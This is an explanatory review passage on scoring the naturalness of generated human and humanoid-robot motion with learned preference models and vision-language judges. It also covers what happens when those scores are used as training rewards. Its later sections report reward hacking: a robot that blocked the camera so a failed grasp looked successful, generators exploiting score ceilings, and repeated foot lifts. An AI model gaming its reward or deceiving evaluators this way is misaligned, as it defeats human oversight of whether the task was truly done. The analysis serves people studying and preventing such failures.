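The researchers gave the annotators guidelines on which faults to reject, rather than simply asking which motion they liked. An expert also checked a tenth of each batch, and the annotators had to redo the batch if they agreed with the expert on less than 90% of the sample. MotionCritic has therefore learned to match the judgments of trained annotators, and it might be less accurate for viewers who forgive a slight drift but dislike a dull performance. The volunteers who compared the HumanAct12 groups had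 not worked on MotionPercept and still broadly agreed with MotionCritic's scores, which is some reassurance.

Disagreement between annotators explains only a small part of the 15% error. In the 312-question check, all ten annotators agreed on 82% of the questions, and any two agreed about 90% of the time. Each annotator's choice produces three pairs, and a second annotator who picks a different clip contradicts only one of them. A second annotator would therefore contradict only about 3% of all pairs, so a perfect metric could score well above 85%.

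However, the annotators do seem to have had some personal standards. When the researchers trained MotionCritic on some annotators and tested it on others, its accuracy fell from 85.1% to 80.1%. Part of the drop may be because the new test pairs were harder, since the ground-contact rule, which needs no training, also lost 3.7 points on them. But jerk's accuracy rose slightly, so it is hard to say how much harder they were. The 80% figure is the safer estimate of how well MotionCritic predicts a new annotator's choices.

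The smaller the gap between two scores, the less reliable the ranking. The published breakdown of right and wrong answers implies that MotionCritic was right on about 59% of the pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.73. The Bradley–Terry formula also predicts 59% for a gap in the middle of that range. A developer should treat such a pair as close to a tie.

MotionCritic can be badly wrong even when the gap between two scores is large. In the worst case, it scored the rejected clip 11.73 higher than the preferred one, which the formula converts to odds of more than 100,000 to 1 in favor of the rejected clip. According to the paper, the score also shouldn't be treated as a distance. Adding small amounts of noise to a motion changes the score steeply and unevenly, so a gap twice as large doesn't mean the motion is twice as bad.

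### Clips from elsewhere

All the training clips came from MDM. Like FLAME, MDM is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into motion in many small steps, so the two may share typical faults such as trembling. Other generators build motion from a learned vocabulary of short pieces and may fail differently, for example at the joins between pieces. The FLAME test is still useful because FLAME had learned from different data, the prompts described other actions, and a new annotator made the choices.

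The table gives the developers' own figure of 81.4% for MotionCritic's accuracy on the FLAME pairs, but Zhao and colleagues report only 67.7%. The test has 201 questions with three pairs from each, so these figures correspond to 491 and 408 correct pairs out of 603. The two papers appear to have used the same pairs, because they agree almost exactly on the accuracy of several simpler scores, including 66.0% for Physical Foot Contact.

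Neither paper explains the difference. If the higher figure is right, MotionCritic loses less than four points on a new generator. If the lower one is right, it does slightly worse than the ground-contact rule, and almost all of its advantage is limited to motion like its training data. Until somebody repeats the test, developers who use MotionCritic on a new generator should first compare its scores with a few hundred human choices about that generator's clips.

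When the researchers ran MotionCritic on AMASS, a large collection of motion capture recordings, the clips with the lowest scores often seemed to defy gravity. In most of these, the performer was using an object that the data leave out. A person leaning on a table, for example, looks as if they should fall when the table isn't shown. A viewer who saw only the figure might also find the motion unnatural, so the score may match human perception and still mislead someone sorting recordings for a complete scene.

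MotionCritic was trained on 60-frame clips and loses some accuracy on longer or shorter ones unless the software first trims or resamples them.

### Adding physics to people's choices

Zhao and colleagues proposed PP-Motion, a score trained jointly on human choices from MotionPercept and labels from a physics simulator. Each clip's physics label is the smallest change that makes the clip run in the simulator.

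To find that change, the researchers trained a controller to move the simulated body and rewarded it for following the clip closely. They trained it first on the whole collection and then separately on every clip. The extra training reduced the average position difference from 69 to 54 mm on FLAME clips and from 55 to 51 mm on the MDM test clips. Some of the original difference therefore came from the controller.

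PP-Motion trains its network with the Bradley–Terry loss and a second loss that decreases as the Pearson correlation between the scores and the physical labels increases. Because correlation doesn't depend on units, the network doesn't have to reproduce millimetres and human preferences on the same scale.

On the MDM test pairs, PP-Motion agreed with people 85.18% of the time, and MotionCritic 85.07%. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that learning physics can improve agreement with people. But the difference is about six pairs out of 5,823, and MotionCritic's accuracy varies by about half a percentage point between training runs. On the FLAME pairs, PP-Motion agreed with people 68.8% of the time, only a percentage point more than the figure Zhao and colleagues report for MotionCritic.

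PP-Motion's gain in measuring physical feasibility is much clearer. Its correlation with the physical labels was 0.73 on MDM clips, compared with 0.33 for MotionCritic and 0.44 for Physical Foot Contact. This gain did not reduce its agreement with human judgments.

The low correlation for MotionCritic also suggests that looks and physics are only loosely connected in this collection. Zhao and colleagues show a pair in which the annotator preferred a clip that floats and slides in the simulator to one that looks worse but is more physically plausible. In another group, the annotator rejected three clips that differ considerably in how well the simulated body can perform them, and only the physical labels record those differences.

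For the first pair, no single score can agree with both the annotator and the simulator. A developer also can't tell from a low PP-Motion score whether a clip looks wrong or is hard to perform, so separate scores for looks and feasibility would be more useful.

### Robots that follow a recording

Roboticists often control humanoid robots with a tracker, a program that has to copy a recorded human motion without letting the robot fall. Researchers usually grade trackers by how far the robot's joints are from those in the recording. This measure has the same weakness as joint error in animation.

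In *HumanTracker*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a preference model called HumanScore. They ran four trackers on the same recordings in simulation and cut the results into five-second clips. Six doctoral researchers in humanoid robotics then compared 6,000 pairs of clips. Mirroring each pair from left to right doubled the total to 12,000, which gives the network more varied training data but adds no human judgments.

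The six researchers applied their criteria in a fixed order. They first checked whether either robot had failed to complete the motion or lost its balance. If neither had, they compared jitter, then foot sliding, then the consistency of the robot's locomotion, and finally the naturalness of the whole body. The fixed order makes the judgments more consistent, but it also builds the designers' priorities into the score. For example, the researchers compared jitter before foot sliding, but a viewer without instructions might forgive a slight tremble more readily than a long slide.

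HumanScore's network receives 539 numbers per frame, including the pose in the recording, the robot's motor commands and the forces on its feet. It can therefore detect bad contact without inferring it from the pose. It also learns from ties, through an extra loss term that is lowest when the two clips have equal scores.

The test used clips from recordings that were not in the training data. Liu and colleagues calculated agreement with the human choices separately for four families of motion and averaged the results:

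| Score | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| HumanScore | 90.8% | 87.4–93.8% |
| Position error of key body points | 84.1% | 79.7–88.0% |
| Joint velocity error | 84.0% | 79.8–87.9% |
| Joint angle error | 80.5% | 76.0–84.8% |
| Foot contact accuracy | 78.8% | 73.7–83.6% |
| Jerk | 72.3% | 67.5–76.9% |

The simple error measures do much better here than on MotionPercept. A tracker is meant to reproduce one specific recording, so distance from that recording is a sensible way to score it. The task may also be easier, because a fall is enough to decide many comparisons.

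HumanScore's lead of almost seven points over the best simple measure is probably real, but part of it may come from identifying which tracker produced each motion. The test pairs came from the same four trackers as the training pairs, and the motor commands may make each tracker easy to identify. Four trackers form six pairings. Suppose people prefer the better tracker 95% of the time in four of them, 70% in another and 55% in the last (invented figures). A score that only identified the trackers and picked the one people usually prefer would be right on 84% of pairs. Giving each pairing the same number of comparisons, as Liu and colleagues did, doesn't prevent this. They acknowledge that they have not tested the score on a new robot, simulator or type of controller. They also collected only one main judgment per pair, so the rate of agreement between the six researchers is unknown.

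### Low joint error and a low HumanScore

HumanScore and joint error sometimes rank trackers in opposite orders. These are the results for two of the trackers, TWIST2 and SONIC, on recordings reserved for testing:

| Motion | Tracker | Completed | Joint error (radians) | HumanScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly dynamic | TWIST2 | 39.9% | 0.112 | 16.9 |
| Highly dynamic | SONIC | 82.1% | 0.118 | 41.0 |
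| Interaction | TWIST2 | 91.3% | 0.111 | 28.3 |
| Interaction | SONIC | 97.6% | 0.128 | 54.6 |

On highly dynamic motion, such as jumps and kicks, TWIST2 has a slightly lower joint error than SONIC but less than half its HumanScore. TWIST2 completed only 40% of the motions, and joint error is measured only until the robot fails, which may partly explain TWIST2's low error. Suppose the error is 0.08 radians in the first half of a routine and 0.16 in the harder second half. A tracker that finishes the routine gets an average error of 0.12, but an equally accurate one that falls at the midpoint gets 0.08.

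The interaction motions, in which performers moved as if handling objects, allow a fairer comparison because both trackers completed more than 90% of them. TWIST2 again had the lower joint error, by a wider margin than before, but SONIC still had nearly twice the HumanScore. Falls can explain little of that difference. Both measures are automatic, however, and the reason to trust HumanScore over joint error is that it matched the human choices better.

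HumanScore uses the Bradley–Terry curve to convert the network's output for each clip into a value between 0 and 100, as if the clip were being compared with one whose output is zero. But human choices don't determine where zero lies. Adding 2 to every output would leave every predicted preference unchanged, yet it would raise a HumanScore of 17 to 60 and one of 41 to 84. The predicted chance that people prefer the second clip to the first would be about 77% either way. A HumanScore of 41 therefore doesn't mean that a robot is 41% of the way to perfect movement.

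### A Turing test for robot motion

In *Towards Motion Turing Test*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether robots move like people, whereas HumanScore grades how well a robot follows a recording. They collected 500 five-second clips of people and 500 of humanoid robots, covering 15 kinds of action and 11 robot models. About half of the robot clips showed real robots and half showed simulated ones. To keep viewers from recognising the robots by their metal bodies, they estimated the pose in every video and put all the motion on the same plain body model.

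Thirty people each rated all 1,000 clips from 0 (completely unlike a human) to 5 (indistinguishable from one), which took them about 17 hours each. The researchers then dropped five raters whose answers didn't fit with the rest, so the high agreement among the remaining 25 is partly a result of that selection. These are some of the average ratings, with real robots only:

| Action | People | Robots | Difference |
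|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.20 | 3.23 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 1.23 | 2.53 |
| Running | 3.73 | 1.47 | 2.26 |
| Standing | 3.80 | 1.97 | 1.83 |
| Walking | 3.92 | 2.61 | 1.31 |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.26 | 1.21 |

Robots came closer to people in steady, repetitive movements than in fast ones. Some of the difference may come from the pose estimation software, which was designed for human bodies and may handle a jumping robot worse than a jumping person. The software may also make a robot look more human than it is.

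A true Turing test would ask viewers which clips showed people, which differs slightly from asking them to rate human-likeness. In some dance pairs, a person imitating a robot and the robot itself got nearly identical ratings. The raters were right, since the person was moving like a robot.

Li and colleagues also trained a network, PTR-Net, to predict the average ratings. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the ratings and were off by 0.58 points on average. But the ratings of people and robots were so far apart that a network could get a high correlation just by telling the two apart. Suppose half the clips show people and average 3.8, half show robots and average 2.0, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.9 (invented figures). A score based only on whether a clip showed a person or a robot would have a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with the ratings. A developer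 using PTR-Net to choose between two versions of a robot's walk would need to know the correlation among the robot clips alone.

PTR-Net also can't detect some obvious faults, because the software removes the body's travel and turning from a clip before the network processes it. A robot that glides over the floor can then give the network the same input as one that steps properly, if their joints move in the same way.

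PTR-Net scored XPeng's IRON, a robot that was not in its training data, at 4.25, encouragingly close to the human rating of 4.36. That human rating is above the average for real people in most of the actions Li and colleagues list, so at least one robot can move very convincingly in some clips. But one highly rated robot is weak evidence that PTR-Net would score a mediocre new robot accurately.

### Vision-language models as judges

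A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images or video. Developers can ask it in plain words to rate a rendered motion, without first collecting thousands of human choices. It can also take the prompt as input, so in principle it can judge whether a figure sat down before waving, which MotionCritic cannot do.

Li and colleagues tested this with their robot and human clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, had a rank correlation of only 0.16 with the human ratings when asked just for a score. Six rated examples raised it to 0.22, and instructions to consider fluency, coordination and stability in turn raised it to 0.23. A general request to reason step by step lowered it to 0.14. Qwen3-VL-Plus gave every clip the same score, so its correlation could not be calculated. PTR-Net had the advantage of training on the same raters' answers, but a model that can barely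 separate people from robots is still unlikely to detect a small foot slide.

*T2MBench* compared six such models with the average ratings of five people on 50 clips. GPT-5.2 came closest to the human ratings on all five qualities that it rated. Its average gap from the human rating ranged from 1.24 points for whether the actions came in the right order to 3.16 points for whether they were complete. Its gap for physical plausibility was 1.48 points, compared with 1.66 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.92 for Qwen3-VL.

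An average gap can be misleading because it doesn't separate harshness from poor judgment. A judge who rates every clip 1.5 points too low still ranks the clips perfectly, while another with the same average gap may rank them almost at random. The 50 clips also came from a single generator, HY-Motion-1.0, but *T2MBench* then used GPT-5.2 to compare 14 generators.

The way *T2MBench* presents the motion also limits what the judge can detect. The software takes every third frame, colours the body parts and joins the pictures into one long strip. This makes the order of the actions easy to follow, but the strip may leave out a foot's jump that lasts a single frame, and slight sliding is hard to measure when each pose is a separate small picture.

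*Video Models are Excellent Motion Models* used Qwen3-VL-32B alongside a study with 43 people, so their answers can be compared. In one experiment, the researchers generated a video from a prompt and extracted the figure's motion. They then gave five poses from it to Kimodo, a motion generator, which filled in the movement between them. The judge and the human viewers compared the original motion with Kimodo's version. In two other experiments, the two motions had less in common or nothing but the prompt. The table shows how often each side found the video-based motion more natural than Kimodo's:

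| Experiment | Vision-language model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt only | 57% | 72% |
| Kimodo fills in between five poses from the video | 11% | 75% |
| Video model follows five poses from Kimodo | 56% | 61% |

In the middle row, the judge rated 84% of the pairs as ties, while people rated only 14% that way. Both versions pass through the same five poses, so they differ mainly in how the body moves from one pose to the next. People apparently saw those differences easily, and the judge mostly failed to detect them.

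The comparison is inexact because the judge assessed 64 pairs in that experiment and each person assessed only eight. If the researchers chose those eight for their visible differences, people would call fewer ties. Still, the selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. A developer who relied on this judge would have concluded that the two methods were about equally natural.

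More recent models may do better, but the available test compares them with another automatic score, not with human judgments. The test is from *HumanScore* (2026), a benchmark for people in generated video that is unrelated to Liu and colleagues' score of the same name. Its six measures are hand-written rules about extra limbs, bone lengths, joint angles, colliding body parts, speed and smoothness. Across 13 video generators, the rank correlation with the rule-based scores was 0.72 for GPT-5.6 Sol's average ratings and 0.80 for Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

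The benchmark's rules rank the generators almost exactly as human viewers did in about 1,200 comparisons, so the two models probably rank the generators reasonably well too. But this agreement is only about how whole generators rank, and a developer who wants to pick the better of two takes needs a judge that is reliable on single clips.

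## What happens when the judgment becomes a reward

A developer can use a score to pick the better of two finished clips, or to train a generator to produce higher-scoring clips. Training is a harder test of the score, because finished clips mostly resemble the ones researchers checked the score on, while training changes the motion in whatever way raises the score. If the score overrates some odd kind of movement, the generator will tend to produce more of it. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

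### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. A person normally writes the formula for the reward, which is hard for something like a graceful backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues replaced the formula with a network trained on human choices.

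Their method runs three processes at the same time. A controller moves a simulated robot and adjusts itself to raise the reward the network predicts. Software selects pairs of one- to two-second clips from that motion, and a person picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The network trains on all the choices so far using the Bradley–Terry model, with each clip's score being the sum of the rewards predicted for its moments.

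They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which changes the predicted probability to

P = 0.9 × (Bradley–Terry probability) + 0.05.

P stays between 5% and 95% however far apart two scores are, so the odds never exceed 19 to 1. MotionCritic's training doesn't limit P this way, so its scores can imply odds as extreme as 100,000 to 1, as they did in its worst error.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. A person made the comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. Each comparison showed two short clips, so the person watched 30 to 60 minutes of motion, roughly 1% of the practice.

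The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand. It multiplied the speed of the backward roll by a bonus for height, joint effort and backward travel. This also produced a backflip, but one they judged much less elegant. That isn't surprising, since nothing in the formula rewards elegance. However, two animations judged by the method's developers are weak evidence that human choices generally produce better-looking motion.

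Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training improved the results and kept the controller from exploiting weaknesses in the reward network. If the network overrates a strange movement, the controller makes that movement more often, so it appears in the next clips people compare. They reject it, and the network learns to score it lower.

This correction fails when the viewer is fooled too. In another OpenAI task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to block the camera's view of it with its gripper, which looked like a successful grasp on video. The reward network had learned the viewers' judgments well enough, but those judgments were wrong, and more comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help viewers judge depth.

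### Fine-tuning a generator with MotionCritic

A simulated robot can't float or pass through the floor, whatever its reward. A motion generator such as MDM outputs poses directly, so only its training keeps the feet on the ground. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* tested whether MotionCritic could improve MDM. The researchers trained an MDM model for 800 steps beyond its original 350,000 on HumanAct12, with two updates per step.

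The first update is MDM's ordinary training on recorded motions and their action labels. For the second, MDM starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a randomly chosen point between 700 and 900 on its 1,000-step scale. It then produces a finished motion in a single step, and MotionCritic scores the result. Because MotionCritic is a neural network, software can calculate which small changes to the motion would raise the score and which changes to MDM's weights would produce them.

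The loss for this update falls as the score rises, up to a ceiling of 12. The paper gives the loss as −σ(12 − s), where s is the score and σ is the logistic curve, but minimising this expression would lower the score, so the minus sign must be a mistake. An added penalty discourages large changes from the motion generated in the previous step. It is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions differ.

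These are some of the results:

| Fine-tuning step | MotionCritic score | FID | Action accuracy | Physical Foot Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.64 | 0.13 | 98% | 0.00095 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 0.17 | 98% | 0.00086 |
| 400 | 2.54 | 0.11 | 98% | 0.0012 |
| 600 | 2.78 | 0.18 | 98% | 0.0013 |
| 700 | 3.45 | 0.54 | 92% | 0.0017 |
| 800 | 2.73 | 0.50 | 88% | 0.0012 |

Almost four fifths of the improvement in the MotionCritic score up to step 600 came in the first 100 steps. Over those 600 steps, FID moved up and down without a clear trend, and action accuracy, which measures whether the motion shows the requested action, stayed at 98%. At step 700 the MotionCritic score peaked, but FID tripled and action accuracy fell to 92%. MotionCritic scored the generator about the same at step 800 as at step 600, even though action accuracy had fallen from 98% to 88%.

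Physical Foot Contact was 37% worse at step 600 than at the start. The feet may have slid more. But a single glitch can improve this score, so training that removes glitches can worsen the score even if the feet slide no more than before.

The ceiling of 12 also mattered because, without it, the generator inflated the scores of a few particular motions, which raised the average while the overall results got worse. Suppose 100 clips each score 2. If five rise to 42 and the rest stay the same, the average doubles to 4. With a ceiling of 12, those five clips could raise the average only to 2.5.

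The ceiling is close to the highest score among the HumanAct12 recordings, but the tuned generator's average is suspiciously high. At step 600 the average was 2.78, against −2.22 for HumanAct12 and −1.10 for AMASS. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people should prefer a typical tuned clip to a typical AMASS recording 98% of the time. Part of the gap comes from AMASS performers using objects that the data leave out, but a developer would need viewers to compare tuned clips with AMASS recordings before believing the 98% figure.

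### What viewers thought of the tuned motion

The researchers also asked new volunteers to compare pairs of clips from different stages of fine-tuning. According to the paper, the volunteers' choices showed that quality improved consistently as training went on. This is better evidence than the rise in MotionCritic's own score, because these volunteers had not labelled the data used to train MotionCritic. The researchers compared clips themselves and saw much less jitter, twisting and floating in the later ones.

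The volunteers' verdict is compatible with the fall in action accuracy because they didn't see the action labels. If the generator responded to "drink" with a smooth, relaxed walk, they could reasonably prefer it to a jerky attempt at drinking. Their preferences support the claim that the motion looked more natural, but the accuracy figures show that it matched the request less often late in training.

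The study also covered only five stages, probably steps 0, 200, 400, 600 and 800, since the researchers evaluated the generator every 200 steps. If so, no viewer judged step 700, where MotionCritic's score was highest and FID was worst. The table appears to describe a single training run, so the damage might come earlier or later in another run. A developer with these results should choose step 400 or 600 over the step with the highest score.

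### Why the same score can't grade the result

The paper warns developers not to use MotionCritic both to train a generator and to evaluate it, because a score can rank nearly every pair of ordinary clips correctly and still be wrong about the clips it rates highest.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 clips. The score is exactly right for 990 of them, and the best of these gets 8. The other ten contain a twitch that people dislike, but each gets 12. Only about 2% of all possible pairs include a twitching clip, so the score agrees with people on at least 98% of random pairs. But a developer who picks the clip with the highest score will get a twitch every time. Training the generator to raise the score makes it produce twitches more often. If the developer then evaluates the generator with the same score, the average will be close to 12 and the training will look very successful.

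MotionCritic's 85% accuracy was measured on test pairs from the original MDM. The further training moves the generator from that version, the less the test applies, so developers can't use the accuracy figure to judge how far they can safely optimise for MotionCritic's score.

MotionCritic's score is so sensitive to small amounts of noise that the quickest way to raise it may be a tiny adjustment that no viewer would notice. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning could help. Such methods compare the scores of whole motions, so they don't have to follow the score's slope at every point. They would still favour the twitch in the example above, because it has the highest score.

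### A foot that keeps lifting

*EasyTune* (Tan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of reward hacking in motion generated from text. One prompt describes a person who stands up, lifts the right foot and sets it back down, but an over-optimised generator makes the person lift the foot continuously. Another describes a person who squats, then stands up and moves forward, but the generator makes the person move forward while still squatting.

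The reward in these cases comes from a retrieval network rather than from human choices. The network turns a description and a motion into lists of features and measures how similar they are. To train it further, the researchers had it retrieve the ten best motions for a description. If the real recording wasn't among them, they treated the recording as the preferred motion and the top result as the rejected one. This needs no annotators, but the rejected motion may also fit the description well, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge when they mention noisy and ambiguous pairs.

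Both failures make sense for this kind of reward. Lifting the foot repeatedly gives the motion more of the features that match "lifts their right foot", and comparing two whole lists of features may not penalise a wrong order much.

EasyTune also makes the optimisation more effective. Earlier methods calculate how the reward depends on every noise-removal step by working backwards through the whole chain. The influence of an early step is then a product of many factors. If each factor were 0.8 (an invented figure), the product of 40 of them would be about 0.0001. Training therefore barely changes the early steps, and the calculation needs a lot of memory. EasyTune instead scores the motion after each step and updates the generator immediately. It reached a reward of 0.75 in 358 seconds, compared with 2,617 for DRaFT, an earlier method.

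A faster optimiser may also reach the point of over-optimisation sooner. These are the results for the generator MLD on HumanML3D:

| Motion | R-Precision, top 1 | Multimodal distance | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 51.1% | 2.97 | 0.002 |
| MLD before tuning | 48.1% | 3.20 | 0.473 |
| MLD after EasyTune | 58.1% | 2.64 | 0.132 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 57.5% | 2.67 | 0.172 |

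After tuning, MLD scores better than real motion on both R-Precision and multimodal distance. Like the reward, both metrics compare the features of a motion with those of its description, although they use a different pair of networks. MLD has therefore done well on metrics very similar to the reward it trained on. The drop in FID is somewhat more independent evidence of improvement.

Tan and colleagues recommend stopping soon after the reward levels off, training only a small set of added weights (LoRA), or adding a KL penalty for departures from another copy of the generator. In the table, the penalty worsens the usual scores only slightly, but there is no measure of how often the generator still repeats a foot lift or merges two actions, which the penalty was meant to prevent.

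They also ran a user study on the first 100 prompts of the test set, with five people judging each motion. Viewers generally preferred the tuned version, and the researchers saw no signs of reward hacking. But an average preference can hide rare failures. If tuning improved 95 clips and ruined five, viewers would still prefer the tuned generator overall. Even if none of the 100 clips failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

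In another test, Tan and colleagues gave the reward network an empty description and compared 50 real motions with 50 from MLD. The real motion scored higher in 48 cases, which they take as a sign that the reward reflects physical realism to some extent. However, the generated clips came from MLD before tuning, so the network may instead have detected features typical of that version, which tuning changes. They acknowledge that the reward lacks physical grounding and that one covering both meaning and physics has yet to be developed.

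### Combining several rewards

An obvious response is to reward several qualities at once. *MotionRL* (2024), which *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* cites, uses reinforcement learning with multiple rewards to match generated motion to human preferences. A generator that makes its motion look more natural by performing the wrong action should then lose reward for that.

Whether this works depends on how the developer combines the rewards. In the MotionCritic results, the MotionCritic score rose by 0.67 between steps 600 and 700, while action accuracy fell by six percentage points. If the developer adds the two together and counts each point of accuracy as 0.05, the combined reward rises from 7.68 to 8.05, even though step 700 is the worse version. Step 600 scores higher only if each point of accuracy counts for more than about 0.11.

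The right weight is hard to know in advance, and a weight that works at one stage of training may fail at another. A firm limit is safer where some loss is unacceptable. For example, the developer could discard any version with accuracy below 97% and choose the most natural of the rest. This rule would stop training before step 700, and the developer would not have to decide how much added naturalness justifies an error.

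Such a limit helps only if it uses a measure that doesn't resemble the reward. R-Precision would be a poor limit for EasyTune because it rises with the reward. For the repeated foot lift, the developer would need a measure that counts the lifts or checks the order of the actions.

### Asking about realism or about success

The question people answer also affects what training rewards. Robot developers sometimes train a controller inside a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. If a prediction is wrong, the controller may learn to exploit the error. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze in which a faulty world model lets an agent pass through a wall and reach the goal in three steps instead of seven.

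If people choose the attempt that does better at the task, they may well pick the faster one and reward the fault. They should reject it if they are choosing the one that looks more physically realistic, because walls are solid. Similarly, if a character has to cross a room, viewers asked which clip shows the character getting to the door better might reward one where the character glides there.

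RENEW uses these answers to repair the world model instead of training a reward. In the Bradley–Terry formula, it replaces the score of a clip with

ℓ = Σ log (probability that the model gives to each observed next state),

so training makes the transitions that people find realistic more likely and the others less likely. It concentrates the questions on situations where several copies of the world model disagree, since their predictions are most likely to be wrong there.

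With 1,600 answers, the accuracy of the predictions in 10-by-10 mazes rose from 87.6% to 97.2%, but only to 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. A world model trained from scratch on comparisons alone needed around a million answers to match one trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

A program supplied all of these answers by checking the true result, so the experiment didn't test whether people respond differently to the two questions. The argument for asking about realism is convincing for a wall, which everyone knows is solid, but less convincing for subtler physics, since viewers of acrobatics missed considerable changes in angular momentum.

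Bhamidipaty and colleagues also used comparisons of single transitions only, and note that smoother movement may need longer segments. Human motion certainly needs them, because a foot that slides 15 mm during a half-second step, recorded at 60 frames per second, moves only half a millimetre per frame, too little for anyone to choose between two single frames.

### Preference scores for humanoid robots

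HumanScore, which Liu and colleagues trained on human choices between robot motions, is the obvious candidate for a reward for humanoid robots. They have used it only to evaluate trackers so far and name reward optimisation as future work. Its network reads data from the simulator instead of a video, so a robot couldn't raise its score just by blocking a camera. But people made those choices by watching videos, so the score may not reflect faults that were hard to see in them.

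HumanScore judges five-second segments of motion. Its agreement with people improved steadily as segment length increased from one second to five. Longer segments reveal drift, repeated jitter and recovery from a stumble. A developer who shortened the segments to get more frequent rewards would lose some of this information.

The 0 to 100 scale would also cause trouble in training. Before scaling to 100, the values in the training data ranged from 0.00000004 to 0.99. Two clumsy attempts could both score practically zero even if people clearly preferred one, so a controller that starts out badly would have little to learn from. The network's output before conversion to this scale distinguishes the two attempts and would make a better reward.

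### A foot-sliding penalty with a free allowance

Detection thresholds look like a sensible way to set a penalty. If viewers can't see an error, there seems to be no reason to spend effort on removing it. Suppose the threshold for a sliding foot is 16 mm for a particular character and camera (an invented figure, but in line with the finding that viewers usually noticed slides of under 21 mm). For a slide of d millimetres in one step, the developer sets

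penalty = k × max(0, d − 16),

where k is a weight. Slides of up to 16 mm cost nothing.

Sliding is often useful to a generator or controller because it can carry the character further for the same leg movement, which helps if the reward also includes reaching a target. Suppose each millimetre of sliding adds b to the reward, and each millimetre beyond 16 incurs a penalty of k. The total reward from sliding d millimetres is then b × d − k × max(0, d − 16). If k is larger than b, the best strategy is to slide the full 16 mm allowed, and making k ten times as large doesn't change that.

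A trained character might settle at 15 mm of sliding per step to leave a margin for error. If it always slides forward, it drifts 1.5 m over 100 steps without any penalty. With steps of 70 cm, the walk is about 70 m long, so viewers might not notice that the character covers 2% more ground than its legs account for. But an animated character could miss a door handle, and a robot whose feet grip the real floor would stop 1.5 m short of the position its controller calculated.

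The slides may not remain invisible either, because a threshold measured on one slide doesn't apply to a series of them. In a two-choice test, a slide at the 75% threshold has a d′ of about 0.95, so a 15 mm slide has a d′ of about 0.89 if visibility grows in proportion to size. If each of ten steps provides independent evidence and viewers combine it perfectly, d′ rises to √10 × 0.89, or 2.8, and they would pick the sliding character 98% of the time. Real viewers will do worse, but ten steps take only about five seconds.

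The same arithmetic suggests a better penalty. Combined visibility depends on the sum of the squared slides, so the developer can penalise that sum instead. A separate penalty on the total drift takes care of the missed door handle. The table compares the three measures for walks of 100 steps, with k set to 1:

| Walk | Penalty with 16 mm allowance | Sum of squared slides | Total drift |
|---|---|---|---|
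| 15 mm forward on every step | 0 | 22,500 mm² | 1,500 mm |
| 15 mm forward and backward in turn | 0 | 22,500 mm² | 0 |
| 1 mm forward on every step | 0 | 100 mm² | 100 mm |
| One slide of 40 mm | 24 | 1,600 mm² | 40 mm |

With the allowance, the single 40 mm slide is the only fault. With the sum of squares, a hundred slides of 15 mm carry the same penalty as one slide of 150 mm. The sum doesn't force every slide to zero. If a slide of length d is worth b per millimetre and its penalty is k × d², the best length is b/(2k), so doubling the weight k halves the slide. The developer can therefore control the result, which is impossible with the allowance. However, the sum may penalize a single large slide too little, since someone watching would see it clearly.

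A model could exploit existing measures of foot sliding in the same way if a developer used them as rewards. *AnimateCanvas* counts sliding only above 300 mm/s, so a foot could move at 290 mm/s and slide 145 mm in a half-second step without penalty. It could also hover at 51 mm, just above the height limit, and not count as touching the ground.

### How well the remedies work

Physical constraints are the most direct remedy for faults such as floating and foot sliding. If a generator's output has to run in a simulator with friction, or if software fixes each planted foot in place, a high perceptual reward can't make up for a slide. Constraints are worth adding even with a good preference model, because MotionCritic's scores correlated only 0.33 with the physical labels used to train PP-Motion. The perceptual reward is still needed, because simulation-based scores tend to be higher for slow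 or frozen motion, and a physically perfect walk can still look wooden. Constraints can also be too strict for a dancer who slides on purpose, so the developer has to decide which feet should be planted without letting the generator choose in whatever way raises its reward.

Fresh human labels help most with errors in the preference model. In the example with 1,000 clips, ten of which twitch, 100 random pairs would contain about two twitching clips. Once training has made twitches common, nearly every new pair will contain one, and people's choices will quickly correct the score. The researchers who fine-tuned MDM kept MotionCritic fixed, so new labels could not correct its scores as the motion changed. A small project can collect such labels quickly. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and at that rate 900 comparisons take 45 to 75 minutes. Picking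 the pairs on which several reward networks disagree can make better use of that time, although it made the results worse in some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks. It will also miss an error that all the networks share.

Labels can't correct errors that the labellers can't see. A slide towards the camera covers a much smaller angle than the same slide across the view, so training on choices from a single camera may turn the slide towards the camera instead of removing it, much as the robot hid its failed grasp. Varying the viewpoint makes the slide harder to hide, but it can also produce contradictory labels, because the same motion may look fine from the front and bad from the side. Showing both views together in each comparison avoids the contradiction but gives the viewer more work.

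Limits on drift from the original generator work against any kind of reward hacking, including kinds that nobody has anticipated. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original generator. In theory, the best possible result produces each motion with a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward/β).

If the original generator produces a twitch 1% of the time, and a twitch scores 4 points more than everything else, the tuned generator will twitch as follows:

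| Strength of the limit (β) | Share of clips that twitch |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 97% |

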